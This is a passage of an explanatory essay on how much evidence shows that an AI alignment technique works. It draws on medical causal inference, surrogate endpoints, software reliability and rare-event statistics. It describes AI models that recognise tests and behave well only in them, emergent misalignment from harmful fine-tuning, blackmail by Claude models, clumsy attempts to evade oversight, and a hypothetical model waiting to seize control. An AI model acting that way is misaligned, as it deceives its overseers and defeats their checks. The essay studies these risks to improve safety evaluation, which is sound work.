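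Some models may have shown their behaviour more strongly than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until each version showed its quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The oracle usually did worst or second worst when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training data. When a second model learned the quirk only by imitating the first model's answers, the success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.3%.

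These results suggest that artificial faults are easier to find than natural ones. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that artificial training can also make faults harder to find, because it damages the model in other ways. The paper re-examined 19 models from the previous study with a logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it makes most likely. The quirk was easier to see in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Training another set of models to answer only yes or no had destroyed their ability to explain their decisions, and an auditor would normally ask for those explanations.

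Szablewski's team looked mainly at how the fault got into the model, and Wang's at how much of the original model survived. These two aspects of realism can have opposite effects on detection, so nobody can correct an audit's success rate by assuming that real faults are always harder to find. The models were also small, and most of the faults were harmless.

A remedy that removes an implanted fault might also fail on one that nobody implanted, because a fault introduced by a little fine-tuning may be easier to remove. The best available check is to try the remedy on both kinds. For example, Anthropic studied blackmail by Claude models, which nobody had implanted. A remedy that worked on both that behavior and an implanted version of it would be much more credible.

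### The extrapolator's circle

Every argument from a stand-in assumes that the stand-in and the target are alike in the respects that matter to the effect. The philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem with this assumption, which he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers seem to need to know how the treatment works in the target before they can tell whether the two are alike in those respects. But if they already knew how it works in the target, they would not need the stand-in.

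Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, argues that evidence about mechanisms can solve this problem. Williamson and Federica Russo had proposed in 2007 that, to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need to show that the cause and effect are correlated after allowing for confounders, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. They do not need to know all the details of the mechanism. For example, large studies linked the heaviest mobile phone use to certain cancers, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, without ruling out a causal link.

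In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the stand-in, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. This avoids the circularity because they can examine those stages without observing the final effect in the target.

Williamson's examples come from the same cancer agency. It had no human studies that measured exposure to benzo[a]pyrene and the relevant cancers. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in people, because the mechanism in animals was well understood and there was excellent evidence of a similar one in humans. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but the agency concluded that this result did not apply to people, because the damage depended on a protein found only in male rats.

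A stand-in that shares a mechanism with its target can still give the wrong answer if something else in the target counteracts that mechanism. Nikolai Anitschkow, for example, showed that dietary cholesterol damages the arteries of rabbits through a mechanism that also exists in humans. Rats fed cholesterol did not develop this damage, which suggested that some species have a second mechanism that counteracts the first. Until someone could rule out such a mechanism in humans, the rabbit experiments did not establish that dietary cholesterol damages human arteries.

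Critics reply that people often misunderstand mechanisms, and that a drug can have opposite effects in different settings. Williamson accepts this and wants both kinds of evidence. For a claim about one model on one set of tests, a well-run comparison with a matched copy can establish the cause even if nobody knows the mechanism. The mechanism matters when a developer wants to apply that result to a different model.

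### Looking for a mechanism inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. To use it to support a claim about a more capable system, researchers would have to show how the technique reduces misconduct in the stand-in, then find a similar mechanism in the capable system. They would also have to rule out a counteracting mechanism, such as an ability to recognise tests and behave well only in them. They could do much of this comparison while the capable system was doing harmless tasks, but not before it exists.

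Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to show the first part for emergent misalignment. Nadaf had an open model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful training, read the same passages twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the passages were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated topics.

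Nadaf then removed activity in those directions at every step of harmful fine-tuning, and the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, so interference with the model alone does not explain the drop. Nadaf also added the activity to the original model, which had received no harmful training. Misaligned answers became more common as the amount added increased, reaching 45.4%, while random additions of the same size had no such effect.

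This is much better evidence of mechanism than a correlation between internal activity and bad answers, because Nadaf changed the activity and the behaviour changed too. It also avoids one weakness of the probes that raised false alarms at sarcasm, which only read a model's activity without testing its effects. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed well behaved because it learned little from the training. The reverse experiment does not have this problem, but it shows only that the activity can produce misalignment, not that misalignment always arises this way.

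Timing mattered here too. Editing the model after harmful training did not remove the tendency in any of three attempts, and in one of them most of the structure re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared.

All the results come from one model. Steel's next step would be to look for the same directions in larger models from other developers and repeat both interventions on them. If the directions were present and had the same effects, developers would have reason to expect a remedy based on them to work in those models too. A measurement of this activity might even serve as a rough equivalent of a drug's concentration in the blood, letting researchers compare doses between models of different sizes.

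### When a surrogate misleads

Surrogate endpoints are measurable stand-ins for outcomes, and GRADE lowers its ratings of evidence that relies on them. The standard warning about them comes from heart disease. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats, reasonably hoping to prevent deaths.

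The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this hope. It selected patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or receive a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs had worked on the surrogate in these patients but multiplied their risk of death by about 2.4. The usual explanation is that the drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms.

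In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need in order to replace the true outcome in a trial. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $D$ for the true outcome. The treatment must affect both $S$ and $D$, and $S$ must predict $D$. The most demanding condition is

$$P(D \mid S, Z) = P(D \mid S)$$

A good predictor of an outcome is not necessarily a good surrogate for it. Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value must also have the same risk, which means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. In CAST, irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs had another effect that the count of those beats did not capture.

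The invented developer's test score could fail in the same way. Suppose an untreated model never recognises tests and takes the prohibited action in 4 of 1,000 test runs. It would take the action at about the same rate in similar conditions in use. Suppose the treated model has the same score, but only because it recognises tests, and would take the action in 80 of 1,000 runs in use. The two models would then have the same value of $S$ but very different values of $D$, depending on whether they received the technique.

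In a real case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the user hadn't asked for a recipe. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mixtures containing 20% or 90% insecure code. With either mixture, at most about 2% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When answers were formatted as code, the misaligned share was 31.2% with the 20% mixture and 43.3% with the 90% mixture.

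Even after further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, models that looked aligned on the standard questions could still misbehave when the prompt contained a hint of code. Unlike the heart drugs, though, these remedies did some good. They often reduced misconduct on the hinted prompts too, but by much less than the standard scores suggested.

Prentice's conditions are difficult to satisfy because checking them requires data on the true outcome. Developers can get such data for common kinds of misconduct, as OpenAI did when it compared the forecasts from Deployment Simulation with behaviour after release. They would also need to check the surrogate separately for each kind of technique, because a score that is reasonably accurate for one can be misleading for another, as it was when Anthropic trained on examples close to the test. No one has data on the true outcome for an AI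 system seizing control, so no one can check the most demanding of Prentice's conditions in that case.

### Testing the process that produces a model

Simulation might let researchers observe the feared outcome itself. In a 2025 talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai suggested testing the process that produces a model, meaning the program that carries out its training, instead of any particular model. Researchers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and simulated inhabitants. In each world, they would run the whole process from the beginning, release the resulting model, and see what happened.

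Each simulated world needs a rule for what counts as failure, such as unfair decisions or the AI taking control from the inhabitants. The world's designers can write this rule as a program. No real people would be harmed, so researchers could let a disaster run to its end. For comparison, they could also run the same worlds with a process that lacks the alignment technique.

The mathematics is simple if the worlds are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. If a process fails in a share $\varepsilon$ of such worlds, the probability that it succeeds in all of $n$ draws is

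$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A process that fails in 1% of worlds would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. So after 300 successes, researchers could be fairly confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of worlds drawn in the same way.

They could not be equally confident about the real world, because nobody drew it from that distribution. Kalai acknowledges this and says researchers would need to find a distribution "from which the real world is a plausible sample". Even that may not be enough. Suppose that one world in 1,000 has a feature that makes the process fail every time, and that the real world has it too. The process would still have about a 74% chance of passing 300 tests, and would then fail in the real world. If the designers never thought of the feature, no number of simulations would reveal the problem.

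Kalai points out that sampling many varied worlds is still better than building one careful imitation of reality, because an error in that imitation could make the whole test worthless. Variety gives researchers more chances to find a failure, and a failure in any plausible world would be informative even if the guarantee did not hold.

Training 300 models, even ones as small as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, would take about 6 million hours of computing on specialised chips, before counting the simulations. More fundamentally, simulated worlds may be too simple to produce a model with dangerous abilities. Designers could make them richer by having existing models write the training data, but that text might contain what those models learned about our world, including how people test AI. Kalai presented the idea as a direction for research, and the talk reported no experiments.

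## Why do these rules fail for rare catastrophes?

Hill reasoned from deaths that had already happened. He accepted evidence from a single nickel refinery because 11 of its men had died of a cancer that was expected to kill fewer than one. The catastrophe that many people fear most from AI, a system permanently taking control from its operators, has never occurred. Hill's most persuasive viewpoints depend on counting cases, and anyone trying to show that a technique prevents this catastrophe has no cases to count.

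Suppose the invented developer builds a simulation in which a model could permanently disable its operators' controls. In 1,000 runs each, neither the model trained with the technique nor its matched copy does so. The strength of the effect, measured as a ratio of rates, is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Counting half an event in each group, as Glasziou and colleagues did for the bead, gives a rate ratio of 1 with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 50. The technique might cut the risk fiftyfold or raise it fiftyfold. A billion runs of each model with no events would give the same ratio and interval.

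Consistency across teams adds little evidence when catastrophes are rare. Suppose five teams each run the treated model 1,000 times and see no catastrophe. The chance of this is 99.95% if the technique has cut the true rate to one in ten million, and 99.5% if the rate is still one in a million. The likelihood ratio is 1.0045, so the agreement of all five teams hardly changes the odds that the technique worked.

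A dose-response experiment would record zero catastrophes at every dose. In the trend test described earlier, both the statistic and its standard deviation would then be zero, even if the highest dose had made the model far safer than the lowest.

Hill thought that experiments could give the strongest support, but comparing a system with a matched copy that lacks the technique can show what the technique prevents only if the copy sometimes fails. The absence of nasal cancer among men who joined the refinery after 1923 was informative because men who joined earlier had developed it. Plausibility, coherence and analogy can be judged without counting failures, but judging them requires knowledge of how the system works, which is scarce for systems that nobody has built.

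### What a run of successes can show

Zeros do limit how high the rate can be. As with Kalai's simulated worlds, the probability of seeing no events in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 0.05:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

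If no catastrophe occurs in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the catastrophe rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean runs and 3 in a million after a million. If the true rate were higher than the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what people believed beforehand.

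A limit of 3 in a million is not reassuring for a product that answers a billion messages a day, since it allows up to 3,000 failures daily. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs a low probability of even one failure in all the product's use. Over $N$ uses that probability is about $Np$, so keeping its upper limit below 1% requires

$$N \times \frac{3}{n} < 0.01, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 300N$$

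The developer would have to test the model 300 times as much as anyone will ever use it.

Showing that a technique lowers a rare risk takes more data than showing that the risk is low. Suppose the technique cuts the failure rate from one in a million runs to one in ten million. With ten million runs of each model, the developer would expect about 10 failures without the technique and 1 with it. If the technique did nothing, each of the 11 failures would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be 24/2,048, or about 0.012. That would be fairly good evidence, but the counts vary by chance, and about a quarter of such experiments would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the treated model never fails, the untreated model must fail at least six times for the result to reach that threshold.

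Ten events without the technique would be ten catastrophes in a trial with real opportunities, but only ten log entries in a simulation.

### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This strictness is reasonable because a system that only just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Two papers from 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software meets such a standard.

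Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

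Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to these figures, which showed each removal making failure about four times rarer. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

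Testing finds frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An alignment team that trains a model on every failure it finds will likewise remove the common ones early, so the model's test record will improve quickly while the rarest failures remain.

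Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep working. Suppose it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, at an unknown but constant failure rate $\lambda$. If every value of $\lambda$ seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives $\lambda$ the probability density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$ afterwards. The program survives a further time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over the possible rates gives

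$$\int_0^\infty t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000, and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. Someone who had strong, justified confidence in the program before the test could draw a stronger conclusion, but very little of their confidence would come from the test.

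A good record for the development method doesn't help much either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all $n$ of its uses, and nobody knew beforehand how often it would succeed, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose an alignment technique has produced five safe models in a row. The formula gives a 6 in 7 chance, or about 86%, that the sixth will also be safe. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that people know the first five were safe and that the sixth is no harder to align.

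Engineers can make up for a shortage of failures in physical structures by testing them under exaggerated stress. A bridge that carries twice its expected load should carry ordinary traffic, because strain rises smoothly with weight. Software usually has no comparable scale of stress, and it can fail on one obscure combination of inputs after handling apparently harder ones. Language models can fail this way too. Asking for answers formatted as Python code brought out misconduct in models that Dubiński and colleagues trained, though the format does not make a question harder in any obvious sense.

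Another method is redundancy. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses and fail independently, they will fail together only once in a million. Engineers tried this with software by having separate teams write the same program, but the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses, but both fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates, because it would have to observe the joint failures. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of an aligned model by that of the AI monitor watching it also assumes that the two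 fail independently.

Navaie treats aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as only an analogy for alignment. Alignment lacks aviation's accident records, well-defined failures and fairly stable conditions, so a precise numerical target would not mean much.

### Self-driving cars and prior confidence

Self-driving cars have an agreed benchmark, the safety record of human drivers. In 2013 American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

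No large fleet will avoid deaths entirely, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their fatality rate to within 20%. If the true rate matched that of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative. Cars can also accumulate the necessary miles in ordinary use because testing can continue after a fatal crash, but it could not continue after an AI system seized control.

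Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply that such calculations ignore everything engineers know before the road test. A conventional Bayesian analysis would include that knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. If the test produces no failures, there is little to correct poorly chosen probabilities, so invented details can determine the result. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. It then uses whichever full set of probabilities consistent with that belief makes the car look least safe.

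Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal $\varepsilon$, and $p$ for the rate that regulators would accept. After $n$ miles without a failure, the worst case places the good cars exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the bad ones just above $p$. The odds that the car is acceptable are then at least

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

Suppose the acceptable fatality rate is that of human drivers and the design goal is one hundredth of that rate, one of the goals Zhao and colleagues mention. The formula then gives the number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence.

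| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

Strong prior confidence therefore greatly reduces the amount of test driving needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that it could make the amount of testing feasible. But engineers need grounds for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car might have a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the car, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. The engineers could also check how often similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved faulty.

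Alignment techniques have no such record for the systems that matter, so a figure of 90% would be little more than a guess. Testing would do little to correct it, because if the acceptable rate of catastrophe is one in a billion runs, it takes at least 690 million runs without a catastrophe to double the odds that a model is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some targets will remain too strict to verify.

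### Why more trials may not help

AI developers can run models much faster than anyone can drive cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described a similar change in software engineering in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. Cheaper computers made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. They added that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit varies with the system and the evidence available.

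Grading errors alone could ruin the comparison of ten million runs per model. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, it will report about 1,000 false catastrophes for each model, and random variation in that number will hide the difference between 10 real catastrophes and 1. People could check the roughly 2,000 flagged runs by hand, but they could not check the millions of others for catastrophes the judge missed.

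Ten million runs may also provide much less information than ten million independent trials. Suppose the developer runs 100 scenarios 100,000 times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the scenario. The developer then has about 100 independent trials. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% of scenarios, rather than 3 in ten million runs.

Conditions also change, and so does the model. A type of prompt that makes the model fail might occur once in 100 million test conversations, then become common when someone publishes it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that trying to repair one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. A developer who retrains a model after a long clean record therefore cannot simply assume that the record applies to the new version.

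A capable system may also choose when to fail, which aircraft software cannot do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model intends to seize control but will wait until it can succeed, and that it can tell when it would not. It would pass every test, just as a safe model would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the model is waiting is still 1% after a billion tests.

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars we observe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument in 2005, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, every living observer would be on a planet that had survived, so we would see that our own planet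 had survived whether or not the collisions were dangerous. By 2005, a collider in New York had already been operating for five years on the basis of a safety report with this gap.

Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year. For AI, the problem applies only to catastrophes that would leave no observers. If systems like today's often caused disasters that killed a million people, many survivors would have noticed.

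### Estimating rare failures from milder ones

When an event is too rare to observe, researchers can study weaker forms of it and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper measures this chance for each prompt, in most experiments by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text, so even a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer can provide information.

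With more prompts, the riskiest one becomes riskier, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way. Write $Q(n)$ for the chance of success that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds once in $10^6$ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would succeed about once in 60 attempts. In practice the team fitted the curve to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set.

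The team checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts, most of them requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecast risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest few. The team's method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to these questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

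These results cover sets of prompts drawn from the same source as the test set and at most 1,000 times as large. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt to the model's refusals. With only ten prompts, a forecast can also change considerably depending on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

A more serious problem is that the curve can predict only the kinds of failure reflected in the data used to fit it. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a signal that always makes the model misbehave, through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate. The highest risk among 1,000 prompts, or among 100,000, would follow the curve closely. Among ten million, it would jump to 100%, and nothing in the smaller sets would have predicted that jump.

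The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has looked for methods that might detect such a jump. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem, estimating how often a small model will choose one particular word fragment as the next one when given random text of a certain type. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, then selected fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

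One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in testing and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input in use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, testers weight each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose they make a suspicious kind of prompt 10,000 times as common as it is in use and see 50 failures in 100,000 runs. If all failures come from such prompts, the estimated failure rate in use is 50/100,000 divided by 10,000, or 5 in 100 million. At that rate, ordinary testing would take an average of 20 million runs to find one failure.

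Importance sampling works only if testers can find inputs that cause the failure. A model might fail only when it receives a signal that they cannot produce, such as a coded message whose key they lack. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a second approach. They measured the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimated how often it would stray far enough to produce the rare output. Their best version split the activity into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, turning 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, much as aircraft engineers had assumed of their separately written programs.

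Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton had corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. They did this partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a scoring rule that can handle an estimate of zero. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned zero, which is a more dangerous error in a safety test than estimating too high. The method that recombined internal activity tended to estimate too high, especially for these outputs.

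Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it could estimate a one-in-a-billion chance by estimating nine successive one-in-ten chances and multiplying them. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. It often did best when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they should be for a catastrophe, the method that overestimated did better.

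All these tests used models with one to four layers, random text and a single word fragment as the "failure". A plan to seize control would involve thousands of words and many actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) moves closer to realistic failures by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given question. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for this change. It still covers only answers that researchers can recognise as harmful by reading them.

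Wu and Hilton hope that better methods could eventually expose a model that behaves well only in training. Testers would define a distribution of inputs that gives at least some small probability to every situation the model might face in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action on inputs drawn from it. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident.

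Near misses are a less mathematical source of evidence. Companies that test self-driving cars record each time a human driver takes over, which happens far more often than a crash. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning, but they reject extrapolating it to support a claim about safety. Takeovers might become rarer because drivers trust the car more, even if its risk of a fatal crash hasn't changed.

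Researchers can estimate a catastrophe rate from near misses only if they know how many near misses occur per catastrophe and the technique does not change that ratio. Suppose 1,000 clumsy attempts to evade oversight occur for every competent one. A technique that eliminated only the clumsy attempts would reduce the total by 99.9% without preventing any of the competent, dangerous ones. Like other surrogate endpoints, near misses can therefore become less frequent while the catastrophe rate stays the same.

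Near misses are more useful for refuting a claim of safety. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory that predicts very few large disasters also predicts the right number of small ones. If a developer's argument implies that models almost never act against their operators, a few confirmed attempts would be strong evidence against that argument, even if they all failed.

### The argument's own chance of error

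Even a correct calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the soundness of the argument:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at $10^{-9}$. If its argument has a $10^{-3}$ chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is $10^{-4}$, the possibility of error adds $10^{-7}$ to the total risk. The total is then about 100 times the stated risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of error. Reducing the stated risk to $10^{-12}$ would make almost no difference to the total.

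A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

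Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the New York collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme claim, made by a physicist in a talk, that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to justify using that number as the actual risk.

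For moderate risks, an error in the analysis could often just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated as higher. But a stated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They admit that their own argument might be wrong too. But if a report states a risk of $10^{-9}$ and their method gives $10^{-6}$, someone who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the report, should still raise the estimate to about $10^{-7}$.

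A safety argument is probably much more likely to be wrong in alignment than in physics. Suppose a developer's tests imply a risk of 1 in a million over the life of a model, if the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If there is a 5% chance that it does not, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. Another billion clean tests would barely change that total, because they would reduce only the 1-in-a-million part.

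Lowering this floor requires another argument that could still hold if the first one failed. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, with each later one covering some of the cases in which the previous one might fail. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so ordinary matter would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. The third was that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have been destroyed. A second argument that an AI system is safe would add much less if both arguments assumed that the system could not tell a test from real use.

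## How much evidence should be required before relying on a technique?

Any argument that an AI system is safe could be wrong, so people who rely on one must decide how much doubt to accept. Hill addressed this problem at the end of his 1965 address, under the heading "The Case for Action". He said that, on scientific grounds, people should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of what depends on the verdict. But doctors who study workplace hazards usually want to act, and he accepted "differential standards" of evidence because a mistaken action does more harm in some cases than in others.

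Hill thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because the restriction would do little harm if the drug turned out to be safe. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil that probably causes cancer in one workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy. Even then, he did not think investigators had to answer every critic before acting. All scientific work is incomplete, but Hill thought this did not entitle anyone to ignore what is already known or to postpone the action it seems to require.

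Hill's examples are all restrictions. With an alignment technique, a developer decides both whether to train a model with it and whether to rely on it, and the consequences of error are very different. The developer usually loses little by training with a technique that turns out to be useless, so modest evidence can justify doing so. Some techniques do harm, as when consistency training increased sycophancy, so the developer still needs to check for side effects. Relying on the technique means doing something that would be dangerous if the technique failed, such as releasing a more capable model or removing human checks. The invented developer could reasonably keep using its technique because prohibited actions fell from 80 to 4, and still refuse to let the model work unsupervised.

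### A simple threshold

Suppose relying on a technique brings a benefit $B$ if it works and a loss $L$ if it fails, while not relying on it brings neither. If the chance of failure is $p$, the expected value of relying on it is

$$(1-p)B - pL$$

This is positive only when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the developer can accept up to a 10% chance of failure. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%.

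The formula separates Hill's two questions. We estimate $p$ from the evidence, but how small it has to be depends on the stakes. Two people who agree that a technique has a 2% chance of failing can still disagree about using it if one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of an agent that runs a power grid.

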